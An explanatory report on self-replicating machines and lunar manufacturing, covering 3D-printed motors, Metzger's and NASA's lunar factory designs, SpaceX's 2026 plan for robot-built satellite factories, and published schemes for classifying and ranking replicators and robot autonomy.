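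The motor is further from being useful. In *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors*, Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues (2025) printed every part, using three printing methods, and assembled them by hand. The motor ran at up to 700 revolutions a minute, and they judged it "too inferior for practical utility". The main problem was the coils, because a motor's turning force rises with the number of turns of wire. The group could wrap only 17 turns of its fragile copper ribbon around each pole, compared with 95 turns of ordinary wire in an earlier version. When they combined ordinary coils with a printed rotor and printed magnets, the motor reached 54% of a commercial motor's speed. So the printed magnetic parts work reasonably well, but the plastic, copper and rare-earth magnets all came from Earth's industry. The group has also built a motor without permanent magnets, which would suit the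 Moon better, but it used ordinary copper coils.

*Fully 3D printed electric motor manufactured via multi modal multi material extrusion*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a motor made with only one modified printer and simple assembly. The motor pushes back and forth instead of turning.

Electronics are the weakest part of Ellery's plan. *3D-Printing Mechatronics Components for Reconfigurable Robotics* (Sankar, Walls Perez and Ellery, 2024) describes a printed motor combined with a simple control circuit, but a person sets the speed by turning a knob. *Multi-Material 3D Printing of a Magnetron* (Valsalan, Walls Perez and Ellery, 2024) presents a design for a vacuum tube that produces microwaves. In simulations, aluminium worked almost as well as the usual copper. The team lacked the equipment to print the cathode, which emits the electrons, or the ceramic seals that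 hold the vacuum.

Vacuum tubes may be good enough for steering a digger around a rock, but they can't replace the computers behind modern AI. A leading AI chip has roughly 100 billion transistors, and replacing each with a 10-gram tube would take a million tonnes of tubes. A factory that made only tubes would therefore have to import chips for anything more demanding, or rely on people or computers on Earth. In 2017 Ellery expected a working prototype, similar to RepRap, in about six years, but eight years later his group was still assembling a motor by hand.

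### Slow machines that wear out

Crude machines work slowly and break down, and may wear out before they have built their replacements. A motor with a fifth of the usual turning force needs gears or a larger frame to do the same job, so there are more parts to make. If every generation took ten years instead of two, as it might with slow printers, the machines would have to last five times as long. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that breakdowns and the wages of operators on Earth would then become serious problems.

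Part of their answer is that the machines don't have to last. They assume most machines are retired after one generation, and that old ones can fill in when new ones fail. This is cautious about output, since many of the old machines would probably still work. But the plan depends on each generation building the next on time, and the spreadsheet doesn't include breakdowns directly.

They also rely on people. At first, operators on Earth would control the humanoids, even though a signal takes about 2.5 seconds to go to the Moon and back. An operator would work in a simulated copy of the site, which responds immediately, and the robot would then imitate what the operator did. Software would keep correcting the simulation to match the real site. Metzger and colleagues think this could work even for screwing parts together by hand. It seems less promising for loose soil or floppy cables, which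 are hard to simulate accurately.

Teleoperation would let lunar industry start before robots could run it, but it gets expensive as the number of robots grows. If each robot worked around the clock with one operator at a time, and operators worked 40-hour weeks, 60 robots would need about 250 operators and 100,000 robots would need 420,000. Teleoperation also wouldn't work in the asteroid belt, where signals take far too long. The plan therefore has the robots gradually take over control, starting with generation 3.0.

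Metzger and colleagues describe the necessary progress with a scale by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which runs from insect through lizard, mouse and monkey to human. Lunar industry would need only the mouse level, at which robots learn from success and failure, and Moravec expected robots to reach it by 2030. AI has become good at abstract reasoning, which the scale puts last, while robots still struggle to assemble furniture. Metzger and colleagues also expected that, after a couple more decades of progress, robots would build chipmaking machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth, which is already difficult.

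People at a lunar outpost would help with repairs that robots couldn't manage. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) calls it "highly desirable" to build up the industry beside an outpost. It estimates that the outpost would take about 22% of the civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station, and that the outpost and developing the industry's hardware would together take less than 30%. On those figures, most of the money would go to the outpost.

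## SpaceX's 2026 plan for lunar factories built with shipped robots

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, wants to use robots to build satellite factories on the Moon. None of the lunar designs described so far had a rocket company behind it, and SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June 2026. But SpaceX has published far less engineering detail than NASA's team did in 1980.

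### From a "self-growing city" to an earnings call

On 2 February 2026, SpaceX announced that it was buying xAI, Musk's AI company. SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* reprints part of the announcement, in which SpaceX proposes lunar factories to make satellites carrying AI computers, and a mass driver to launch them. A mass driver is a long track that accelerates cargo with electromagnets, so it needs no rocket fuel. The factories and mass driver together could put 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into space each year. Data centres in space would also help pay for "self-growing bases on the Moon".

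Six days later Musk wrote that SpaceX had already shifted its focus to "building a self-growing city on the Moon". In the post, quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026), he estimated that the city might take less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for one on Mars. Rockets can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two, so SpaceX could correct its mistakes much faster there. On 11 February Musk told xAI's staff that launches from Earth might eventually add one terawatt of AI satellites a year, and that going beyond that would require factories on the Moon.

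SpaceX was more careful with investors before it sold shares to the public in June. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that the company warned them its lunar plans relied on unproven technologies. US law requires companies to disclose risks, so the warning is only weak evidence that SpaceX's managers had doubts. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for American investors, lists "Establish the lunar economy" as one of its growth strategies, but manufacturing on the Moon as a future market, alongside asteroid mining.

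On SpaceX's first earnings call, on 4 August, an analyst asked how robots fitted into the business. According to the captions published by SpaceX (2026), its president, Gwynne Shotwell, answered that robots would need a lot of internet capacity. Musk then said that SpaceX would land a large tonnage on the Moon and build factories there, and that robots "will be helpful with that". He said that lunar manufacturing would make it possible to build the mass driver. With solar panels and radiators also made on the Moon, he said, SpaceX could reach a thousand times Earth's economy "in terms of intelligence launched to space", which is not a standard economic measure.

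eWeek's *SpaceX Envisions Robots Building AI Satellite Factories on the Moon* (2026) reported that SpaceX had disclosed no plan for deploying the robots, no budget and no timeline. It hadn't even said which robots it would use. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, presumes that Musk is counting on Optimus, the humanoid made by his car company, Tesla.

### What the Moon would supply

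Meyerson (2026), in *Commercial Space Is Humming Along. Let’s Get Ready For Hyperdrive*, summarises the lunar part of the prospectus. Lunar materials would provide most of each satellite's structure, and the more valuable components, such as chips, would come from Earth. Meyerson's company, Interlune, plans to mine the Moon and would benefit from cheaper transport. Gerut (2026), in *‘Pure insanity’*, names the lunar materials as aluminium, titanium and silicon. SpaceQ's *Scaling its orbital data centre* adds that chips would "initially" come from Earth, which leaves open making them on the Moon later.

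| Item | Where it would come from |
|---|---|
| Satellite structures | The Moon, probably using aluminium and titanium |
| Solar panels | The Moon, using silicon from the soil |
| Radiators, which get rid of the computers' heat | The Moon, probably using aluminium |
| Fuel and water | The Moon |
| Chips | Earth, at least at first |
| Mass driver | Unclear (Gerut describes shipped components, but Musk said that lunar manufacturing would make it possible) |
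| Machines that refine soil and make parts | Earth, at least for the first factory |
| Robots | Earth, presumably |

The satellites seem well suited to this division of labour because their solar panels and radiators are large, repetitive structures made mostly from common elements. The first model would supply 120 kilowatts to its computers, and its panels and radiators would span 70 metres.

Launching the satellites might be harder. A satellite has to reach about 2.4 kilometres a second to escape the Moon. If the mass driver accelerated it at ten times Earth's gravity, the track would have to be about 29 kilometres long. At a hundred times Earth's gravity, 3 kilometres would be enough, but the folded panels and the computers would have to survive the force.

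### Building a factory is not replication

SpaceX's robots could build a satellite factory without replicating. If 100 robots arrive from Earth and make 10,000 satellites, the Moon still has at most 100 working robots. Replication begins only if the site also makes robots or the machines that make them.

Three versions of the plan show how much this matters. All three use the same soil, make the same satellites and import their chips.

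- *Satellites only.* Earth ships every robot, refinery and machine tool.
- *Satellites and robots.* The site also makes robots, but with machines shipped from Earth. As at Fanuc, the robots can multiply but the factory can't.
- *Satellites, robots and machines.* The site also makes refineries and machine tools, so the factory as a whole can copy itself as long as Earth sends the missing parts.

The numbers below are invented. In the first two versions, 1,000 tonnes of machinery arrive from Earth each year for ten years. Robots make up a fifth of the machinery, so a site that makes its own robots can use the whole shipment for other machines, if we ignore the small mass of the robots' chips. In the third, the site starts with 1,000 tonnes from Earth, its machinery doubles every two years, and 5% of the mass of new machinery is imported.

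| What the site makes | Shipped in ten years (tonnes) | Machinery after ten years (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Satellites and robots | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| Satellites, robots and machines | 2,550 | 32,000 |

Making robots on the Moon gives only a quarter more machinery than the first version, because refineries and machine tools still have to come from Earth. The third version, which makes everything except the last 5%, gives more than three times as much machinery as the first with about a quarter of the shipments. But the third site would spend most of the ten years making machinery, while the first could make satellites as soon as it was ready. If the first robots couldn't build copies of themselves without a factory, the third version would be indirect replication.

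The word "self-growing" could describe even a site that made only satellites, so it doesn't show which version SpaceX intends. Such a site could grow in some ways without making any of its own machinery. It could use some of the solar panels to power itself, and its robots could pave roads and build walls from soil. SpaceX doesn't seem to have said that the site would make robots or machine tools, so its description is closest to the first version.

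### Could shipped machines be enough?

In the prospectus, SpaceX expects its satellites to provide more than 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, so launching 100 gigawatts a year would mean lifting about a million tonnes. At the same ratio, the 500 terawatts a year in the February announcement would weigh 5 billion tonnes, more than twice the world's annual steel production.

Whether shipped machines could make that much depends on how productive they are. NASA's seed would have made its own mass in products each year, and at that rate SpaceX would need 5 billion tonnes of machinery on the Moon. Musk hopes eventually to launch 10 million tonnes a year from Earth. Even if all of that were machinery landed on the Moon, delivery would take 500 years. But NASA's seed had to make every kind of part it contained. A factory that made only a few simple products might produce 100 times its own mass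 each year, so 50 million tonnes of machinery, or five years of shipments, would be enough. SpaceX might therefore reach even its largest target without replication, but only if its factories were extremely productive.

Importing the chips would be harder at 500 terawatts a year. If Earth sent 10 million tonnes of components a year for 5 billion tonnes of satellites, imports could make up only 0.2% of each satellite, or 2.4 kilograms of a 120-kilowatt satellite weighing about 1.2 tonnes. Musk described the satellite's computer as a version of an Nvidia machine with 72 processors, which leaves 33 grams per processor for the chip, its memory and everything else that comes from Earth. At 10 terawatts a year, each satellite could have 120 kilograms of imports, which looks like plenty. Shipping chips is therefore a sensible way to start, but SpaceX would probably have to make them on the Moon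 to reach 500 terawatts.

### Starship still has to deliver the cargo

Everything on the site would arrive on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), written for European buyers, lists delays to Starship first among its key risks. By early August 2026 the rocket had made 13 test flights, the last ending in a soft splashdown in the Indian Ocean on 24 July. But it had never put a usable payload into orbit, according to *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)* (2026). SpaceX intended to do so on the next flight, which it hoped to launch by the end of August.

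Landing on the Moon is much harder. Starship uses most of its fuel to reach Earth orbit, so other Starships have to refuel it there before it can go on. As of February, SpaceX had repeatedly delayed its first demonstration of this refueling, according to SpacePolicyOnline. Shotwell told investors in August that Starship would dock with NASA's Orion spacecraft in 2027, then land cargo on the Moon without a crew, and then land people in 2028. Particle.news' *SpaceX Shifts to Moon-First Plan, Targets Uncrewed Landing in March 2027* had relayed an earlier target of March 2027 for the uncrewed landing. That date looks too early if the landing now has to wait for the docking.

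Musk expected Starship to fly at least once a day within a year, and eventually to carry a million tonnes a year into orbit, 400 times what SpaceX's Falcon rockets carry now. A few successful landings would be enough to test small machines on the Moon, but not to supply an industry there.

### Solar cells from imitation soil

Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, has done some of the most relevant work on lunar materials. Its Blue Alchemist process melts imitation lunar soil and passes an electric current through it to separate the oxygen from iron, silicon and aluminium. Blue Origin then purifies the silicon and makes it into solar cells. According to *How to build a lunar mass driver*, a post by an engineer who works on metal extraction at the company Terraform, the process has produced a working solar panel.

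This is good evidence that lunar soil can supply one of the main parts of SpaceX's satellites. Together with the aluminium that Ellery's group and others have extracted from imitation soil, it makes the list of materials look reasonable. Neither result shows that robots could run the whole process on the Moon, where they would have to dig real soil, repair the furnace and make thousands of panels. SpaceX doesn't appear to have published any soil tests. It is building a solar panel factory in Bastrop, Texas, which should give it experience with the later steps but not with lunar soil.

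The Terraform engineer's main concern is energy. Lunar rock is similar to basalt on Earth, which contains nearly every metal mixed together. A tonne of basalt contains about $1,300 worth of metal but sells for $20 as gravel, because separating the metals takes too much energy.

This objection is weaker for satellites made mostly of aluminium and silicon, which are plentiful in the soil. Aluminium smelters on Earth use roughly 15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. At SpaceX's ratio of 100 watts per kilogram, each kilogram of satellite would generate that much energy in about six days of constant sunlight. If making each kilogram on the Moon took 20 times as much energy, generating it would take about four months. So if SpaceX can make panels that light from lunar soil, energy wouldn't rule out the plan, but the first factory would still need a large power supply from Earth.

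### Robots in dust, vacuum and a two-week night

Jim Cantrell, an early SpaceX executive, told Gerut that robots need only electricity and a little lubrication in their joints. Neither is simple to provide on the Moon. Ordinary lubricants evaporate in a vacuum, and there is no air to carry heat away from motors and computers. Jaret Matthews, a former SpaceX engineer whose company Astrolab builds lunar rovers, said the dust is abrasive, jagged and electrically charged, so it jumps onto solar panels. A machine's sunlit side can be above 100°C while its shaded side is below −180°C.

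Away from the poles, a robot that used 500 watts throughout the two-week night would need 168 kilowatt-hours of energy. Lithium batteries that held this much would have a mass of around 670 kilograms, several times that of a typical humanoid. Cantrell thinks the site would need nuclear power. The alternatives are to build near a pole, as Metzger and colleagues proposed, or to stop work for half of every month. China's Yutu-2 rover, which has survived many lunar nights since 2019, shuts down until morning.

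Like NASA's team, Matthews thinks human workers would be too expensive and in too much danger, and expects the factories to be fully robotic, launched in pieces and assembled on the surface. Cost and danger are good reasons to want robots, but they aren't evidence that robots can do the work. Humanoids in factories on Earth still mostly move things around, and none seems to have worked on the Moon. Drexler's case for simple, specialised machines seems to apply to the first lunar factory too.

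### Critics and supporters

The engineer Robert Zubrin, who has campaigned for decades for people to settle Mars, called Musk's plan for a lunar city "nonsense". The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* summarises his argument that the Moon lacks resources a self-sustaining city would need, that rockets can't easily refuel there, and that data centres in space may never compete with those on Earth. Musk has partly conceded the point about fuel, writing that it is "relatively scarce on the Moon" and that ships for Mars should therefore leave from Earth. He says he favours the Moon over Mars because it is faster.

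Zubrin's point about resources applies more to a city than to a satellite factory, because people need large amounts of water, carbon and nitrogen, while a factory could import small amounts and recycle them. But the more of its own machinery the factory made, the more kinds of material it would need, so his point would apply more strongly as the plan moved towards replication.

Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, thinks a lunar satellite factory would probably make economic sense. He told Kovac, in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, that fuel is the most expensive part of a launch, and that leaving the Moon takes much less of it. His claim about cost is wrong for today's rockets, because the fuel costs far less than the rocket. It would be closer to the truth for a fully reusable Starship, but cheap launches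 from Earth would also strengthen the case for building the satellites in Texas. The savings on launches from the Moon would have to pay for a whole new industry there, including every machine that had to be shipped from Earth.

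## Published ways of classifying self-replicating machines

Freitas and Merkle divide manufacturing systems into *productive nonreplicators*, which make other things but can't copy themselves, *nonproductive replicators*, which make only copies of themselves, and *productive replicators*, which do both. SpaceX's lunar factory would make only satellites, so it would be a productive nonreplicator, like nearly all factories on Earth. Viruses are nonproductive replicators, and NASA's lunar factory would have been a productive replicator.

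A machine's class depends on what is counted as part of the machine. Fanuc's factory makes robots but not other factories, so it is a productive nonreplicator. The robot arms inside it are productive replicators if assembling copies from delivered parts counts as replication, as Freitas and Merkle suggest elsewhere.

### A map with 137 properties

This division is a small part of a map of possible designs that Freitas and Merkle drew up to guide engineers. They first review eight earlier classifications, including the Johns Hopkins group's division into direct and indirect replication. Their own classification, which they call "crude but comprehensive", has 137 properties sorted into 12 dimensions and four groups.

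| Group | Dimensions | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Control, information, substrate (what the machine takes from its surroundings) | Who or what directs the copying? |
| Structure | Overall structure, passive parts, active subunits | Which parts move under their own power? |
| Function | Energy, movement, replication process | Does one machine copy itself, or does a whole factory? |
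| Outputs | Performance, structure of the products, ability to evolve | What else can the machine make? |

Each property can take several values. Freitas and Merkle calculate that the map distinguishes more than 10⁷⁰ kinds of replicator, which works out to a little over three values per property. Engineers have explored very few of these kinds.

The map doesn't rank these kinds. Many of the properties, such as the type of mechanism that joins parts, don't run from worse to better. Freitas and Merkle estimate that, at the molecular scale, a mill-type mechanism would use about a hundredth as much power as an arm-like manipulator. But an arm could probably do more varied work, so the better choice depends on the product.

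Other properties can be ordered, but one machine can be ahead of another on some and behind on others. If there were twelve such properties, all independent, and two machines were equally likely to be ahead on each, one machine would be ahead on all twelve in only about one comparison in 2,000. The real chance is higher, because Freitas and Merkle note that some dimensions are strongly interdependent. Still, anyone who wanted to rank the machines would have to decide how much each property matters, because the map doesn't weight them.

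Some of the properties are more relevant to safety than to how much help a machine needs. For example, a designer could limit the number of generations, but Freitas and Merkle point out that this wouldn't prevent runaway replication without also limiting the number of copies per generation. If every robot made a thousand copies, the third generation would have a billion robots.

### Copying, evolving and manufacturing

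Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of the subject, sort self-replicating machines by what people want from them:

- *Standard-replicators* build faithful copies of themselves.
- *Evo-replicators* make copies that can vary, so that later generations evolve by natural selection.
- *Maker-replicators* also manufacture other goods, under people's direction.

Writers were discussing machines that copy themselves by the late 1600s. Darwin's theory of evolution prompted the idea of evolving machines in the 1860s, and engineers became interested in manufacturing in the 1940s and 1950s.

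The classes can overlap, and they aren't successive steps. Von Neumann wanted machines that could both evolve and make a wide range of products, so Taylor and Dorin call his design an "evo-maker-replicator". More often the two aims conflict. The owner of a lunar factory would want the thousandth copy to behave like the first, and designers of maker-replicators usually treat evolution as a danger to prevent.

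So far, evolution has worked much better in software than in physical machines. *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of the book, describes Tierra, a system that the ecologist Tom Ray built in the early 1990s. Programs in Tierra copied themselves in a computer's memory with occasional errors. Some evolved into parasites, which reproduced by using their neighbours' code. These programs can evolve in a way that NASA's factory was never meant to, but they can't make physical parts.

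The classification also leaves out how much a machine receives ready-made. Taylor and Dorin define a self-reproducing machine as one that collects and processes its own raw materials, which would exclude any robot that starts from finished modules. Yet *More Recent Developments* treats the Johns Hopkins robots and Cornell's towers of cubes as standard-replicators. This puts a tower that stacks four delivered cubes in the same class as a machine that starts from ore.

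Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, use the same three classes. They also write that factories where robots build other robots "have never existed in the real world", although Fanuc's robots were by then assembling thousands of robots a month. They had just mentioned humanoids from a film and a play, so they may have meant factories where humanoids build humanoids, or factories with no people at all. The three classes don't distinguish either kind of factory from Fanuc's.

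The RepRap wiki page *RepRec Pick & Place Robots* uses a narrower term, RepRec, for a robot that assembles copies of itself from parts made elsewhere. A RepRap makes parts but can't assemble them, and a RepRec would do the opposite, so neither is a higher level of self-replication than the other.

### Grading a machine by what it needs from outside

According to *More Recent Developments*, Konrad Zuse, a German engineer who built some of the first computers, used the word *Rahmen* (frame) in 1967 for everything outside a machine that it needs to copy itself. A frame can include raw materials, energy, information, finished parts and tools. Zuse suggested that a machine is more autonomous if its frame is simpler, a principle that could be used to rank self-replicating machines.

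This works well when one machine needs everything another needs and something more. A robot that needs steel and electricity is more autonomous than one that needs steel, electricity and finished motors. A machine that needs only chips is harder to compare with one that makes its own chips but needs a technician, and Zuse doesn't seem to have given a way to measure a frame's complexity. He thought the most practical design would leave information and control outside the machine, though he admitted people might then question whether it was self-replicating. He began building an assembly machine from standard modules but gave up in 1974.

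*The Next Evolution*, a later chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, distinguishes two of the things a frame can supply, parts and materials. It calls closure in parts *production closure* and closure in materials *material closure*. The Autofac would have a good deal of production closure but no material closure.

Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, order machines by "generation rank", which reflects whether a machine's offspring can themselves reproduce. They prove that in most cases the offspring have a lower rank than the parent, so each generation can do less than the one before, but that a machine above a certain threshold can avoid this. The rank does not measure how independent a machine is of human help. The Johns Hopkins robots would presumably be above the threshold, since their copies could make copies, although people prepared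 all four pieces.

In 2005, Lipson's group at Cornell suggested that it would be useful to allow for "intermediate levels of self-replication", according to Bradbury's report at the time, *Self-replicating robots and degrees of self replication*. But the measure that Lipson and Adams later published in *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* is continuous and has no named levels.

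### Scales of robot ability

Some recent scales rank robots by how well they work, regardless of what they make. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, defines five levels to help companies judge which jobs robots can do profitably. The levels are based on a robot's *agency* (how well it perceives and plans) and its *dexterity* (how well it moves and handles things).

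| Level | What the robot can do | Use in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Scripted motion | Repeat programmed movements in surroundings arranged for it | Standard in car and electronics factories |
| 1. Intelligent pick and place | Recognise items in varying positions and pick them up | Sorting parcels |
| 2. Autonomous mobility | Find its way through unfamiliar places and over rough ground | Early use inspecting building sites and refineries |
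| 3. Low-skill manipulation | Handle varied objects in simple jobs that need no fine sense of force | Early trials in kitchens, laundries, factories and warehouses |
| 4. Force-dependent tasks | Do delicate work that depends on sensing force and weight | Research only |

Each level adds new abilities to the one before, but none requires a robot to make other robots. A robot plumber that could find a leak and tighten the joint would be at Level 4 even if it had never made a part. Knuhtsen and colleagues mention robots that build identical robots only as something Level 4 might make possible.

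Even a Fanuc factory where robots already build robots counts as only Level 0, because people have programmed the robots and arranged their surroundings. One example of a Level 4 task is driving a screw on the correct threads. Yaskawa's arms already fasten screws reliably, but in a factory where the screw and the hole are close to their expected positions. A Level 4 robot would have to do it almost anywhere. The levels therefore show roughly how much preparation a robot needs from people, which matters for self-replication, but not how much of another robot it can build.

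A Fanuc representative said the factory builds a robot every 80 seconds. If it ran day and night, it would make about 32,000 a month, three times the capacity the company reported for 2021. Either the line stops for much of the day, Fanuc has expanded a lot, or the figure is wrong.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) was written to give lawmakers definitions they can use in bills. It classifies a robot's body separately from its control system, because the same arm can run different software. It groups bodies by whether they handle things, move around, or do both, as humanoids do. Autonomy depends on how much of the planning people do across tasks, actions and motions. For example, bolting a motor to a frame is a task, picking up a bolt is an action in that task, and closing the gripper is a motion in that action.

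- *Non-autonomous*: people plan the actions and the motions, either in advance or by remote control.
- *Low-autonomy*: people specify the possible actions, but the control system plans the motions and adjusts them to what its sensors detect.
- *High-autonomy*: the control system plans the actions too.

The levels of autonomy are ordered, unlike the types of body. The Foundation for American Innovation's example of high autonomy is a robot that someone tells to load the dishwasher, so a robot can reach the top of this scale too without making anything. The lowest level includes both programmed robots and remotely controlled ones. That may be fine for a law, but it groups arms that can work alone all night with arms that need an operator the whole time.

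The table shows what several machines do towards making robots and how they rate on both scales. Knuhtsen and colleagues rated Fanuc's factory, and the other ratings are estimates based on the scales' definitions.

| Machine | SemiAnalysis level | Autonomy | Contribution to making robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanuc's assembly arms | 0 | Low, if they use sensors to correct their movements | Assemble robot arms |
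| RepRap | 0 | Non-autonomous | Prints plastic parts for a copy |
| Columbia's five-module "seal" | No clear level | Non-autonomous | Collects modules for a copy while a person steers |
| UBTECH's Cruzr robots | About 3 | Probably low | Carry materials |
| An imaginary robot plumber | 4 | High | None |

The machines that do the most to build robots rank near the bottom of both scales. Both scales rate one robot at a time, so they leave out factories and the work of setting them up. Yet Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that installing a new type of car-body line in an existing factory can cost four to six times as much as the robots.

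### Is there a newer scale for self-replication itself?

No scheme published in 2025 or 2026 seems to rank degrees of robot self-replication. Such a ranking could exist in a company's internal plans, or in a Chinese or Japanese technical standard that English-language researchers don't cite.

*Robotic Budding* contains a number that looks like a degree of self-replication but measures something else. Lipson's group, now at Columbia, defines it as

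σ = (original modules in the parent + new modules in the copy) ÷ all modules in both

When the five-module seal copied itself, the parent kept its five modules and the copy consisted of five new ones, so σ was 10 ÷ 10, or 1. If the two robots had swapped two modules each before separating, σ would have been 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. The number distinguishes budding, in which the parent's body stays intact, from division, which splits that body between the resulting robots. People made all the modules in either case, so a higher σ doesn't mean the robot did more of the work.

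In May 2025, Forethought described three stages of industrial growth in the order it expects them. It expects AI-directed human labour to come before robot factories because that requires only better AI. But all factories that copy themselves without people fall into the last two stages, which differ in how small and fast the machines are, so a factory that imported its chips could be in the same stage as one that made them. Cotra's adequacy, parity and supremacy (2026) compare what an industry could produce with and without people, and an industry could reach all three without making any of its own machines. The generations that Metzger and colleagues described in 2016 are closer to a set of levels than either of these, but they are steps in one plan for the Moon, and Fanuc's factory would not fit any of them.

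## Why the cases do not form a single ladder

No published classification supplies a set of levels, but it might still be possible to rank the eight cases in a single order. The table compares them, and its ratings for generality are rough judgements. RepRap and the Autofac have separate rows because they leave very different work to people.

| Case | What gets copied | What the machines do | Closure fraction | Human work remaining | Generality of the robots | What existing industry supplies | Replication time | Status |
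|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanuc's factories | Robot arms, not the factory | Assembly, some fabrication | Unknown | Design, programming, major repairs, some assembly | Low | Metals, chips, other parts, power | A month or less for the arms, if under 8,000 work there | Operating |
| UBTECH's Liuzhou plant | Humanoids, not the plant | Carrying, some assembly | Unknown | Some assembly, amount unknown | Medium | Nearly all parts | Unknown | Operating |
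| Johns Hopkins robot | The whole robot | Assembly | None of its 4 pieces | Making the pieces and setting them out | Very low | Every piece | 135 seconds | Demonstrated |
| RepRap | Plastic parts of the printer | Fabrication | 13% by number of parts, 48% without fasteners | All assembly and adjustment | Low | Motors, electronics, rods, plastic | About 3 days for the printed parts | Operating |
| Autofac | The whole workshop | Fabrication, assembly | Unknown | Deliveries, help when the AI gets stuck | High | Steel, electronics, power, a data centre | 5 weeks (estimate) | Designed |
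| Self-sufficient industry on Earth | AI systems and all the industry they need | All three stages | 100% by definition | None | High | Nothing from outside itself | A year or more (estimated doubling time) | Hypothetical |
| NASA's lunar factory | The whole factory | All three stages | Goal of 100%, worked out only for elements | Supervision from Earth | Low to medium | The seed, then little or nothing | 1 working year (assumed) | Designed |
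| Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry | A more advanced generation | All three stages | Rises to 100% | Steering at first, almost none at the end | Medium | Electronics, until generation 6.0 | 2 years per generation (assumed) | Designed |
| SpaceX's lunar factories | Nothing, as far as SpaceX has said | All three stages, for satellites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Chips, robots, probably the machinery | None announced | Announced |

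RepRap's closure fraction is the only one above zero that comes from counting the parts of a real machine. The other high figures are goals or, for the self-sufficient industry, part of the definition. None of the systems in the table that could do without ordinary industry has been built, and the existing machines all depend heavily on it.

### When one case ranks above another

One case ranks above another if it is at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. If each case is higher on some axis, neither ranks above the other. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order.

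Some pairs are easy to rank. Each stage from 2.5 onwards in Metzger and colleagues' plan makes at least as many kinds of thing as the one before, imports no more and needs no more human control. But cases that different people built for different reasons are rarely so easy to rank.

Take the Johns Hopkins robot and Fanuc's factories:

| Axis | Johns Hopkins robot | Fanuc's factories | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
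| What gets copied | Everything that does the copying | The arms only | Johns Hopkins |
| Stages of production | Joins four pieces | Machines castings, makes motors, assembles arms | Fanuc |
| People during copying | None | People at several steps | Johns Hopkins |
| Generality | One fixed routine | Many models of arm | Fanuc |
| Replication time | 135 seconds | Up to a month | Johns Hopkins |

Any set of weights for the axes produces a full ranking of the cases, but different weights can produce different rankings. Most engineers would probably call Fanuc's factories a greater achievement than the robot, and they may be right, but they would be giving some axes more weight than others. Suppose the robot scores 1 for control and 0 for fabrication, while Fanuc scores 0.6 and 0.4 (all four numbers are invented). If control gets a weight of w and fabrication gets 1 − w, the robot's total is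 w and Fanuc's is 0.4 + 0.2w, so the robot ranks higher when w is above 0.5.

NASA's lunar factory and the Autofac also have no clear order. NASA's factory would cover more stages of production and depend far less on outside supplies, but the Autofac would copy itself faster. The Autofac's robot would also do many different jobs, while most of NASA's robots would specialise in one.

Even a single column of the table can be hard to rank, since neither RepRap's printing nor the Johns Hopkins robot's assembly is clearly the higher achievement. Exactness, which the table leaves out, is harder still, because it isn't obvious whether more or less exact copying should rank higher. Centauri Dreams (2017) notes that the first copies in Metzger and colleagues' plan would be neither complete nor faithful, which sounds like a defect. But Freitas's copies wouldn't be exact either, because he wanted people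 to be able to improve each new lunar factory by remote control.

Status works better as a guide to how far to trust the rest of a row than as an axis. If it were an axis, no paper design could rank above an operating factory, however much more the design would do.

### Does speed belong in the levels?

Replication time looks like the easiest column to put in order, since it is a number. But large things tend to take longer to copy themselves, so it could be mostly a measure of size. Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some built and some only proposed. Their trend line is

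t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

where t is the time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. On this line, something 16 times as heavy takes twice as long to copy itself. A one-kilogram machine takes 206 days.

The next table compares the line with several machines, including two that Freitas and Merkle plotted: a self-replicating space probe that Freitas designed and the "auxons" that Lackner and Wendt proposed. The mass of the Johns Hopkins robot is a guess, but a tenfold error would change the trend time by a factor of less than two.

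| Machine | Mass | Time on the trend line | Designers' or measured time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's space probe | 443 tonnes | 15 years | 54 years | 4 times slower |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 working year | 10 times faster |
| Metzger and colleagues' first set of machines | 7.7 tonnes | 5 years | 2 years | 3 times faster |
| Autofac | 50 kg | 18 months | 5 weeks | 16 times faster |
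| Auxon | About 20 kg | 14 months | 4.6 months | 3 times faster |
| Johns Hopkins robot | About 1 kg | 7 months | 135 seconds | 130,000 times faster |

Freitas and Merkle describe the probe, the lunar factory and the auxons as all close to the line. A factor of ten looks small on a chart that covers nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass, but for anyone planning a lunar factory it is the difference between one year and ten. NASA's figure is also weak evidence for any trend, because the team started by assuming it.

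The biological data are also inconsistent. Freitas and Merkle use "replication time" to mean the length of pregnancy for mammals, the time until first flowering for trees, and the time between cell divisions for bacteria. Mice would have a longer replication time if it were measured until the offspring could reproduce, because a newborn mouse can't have offspring for weeks.

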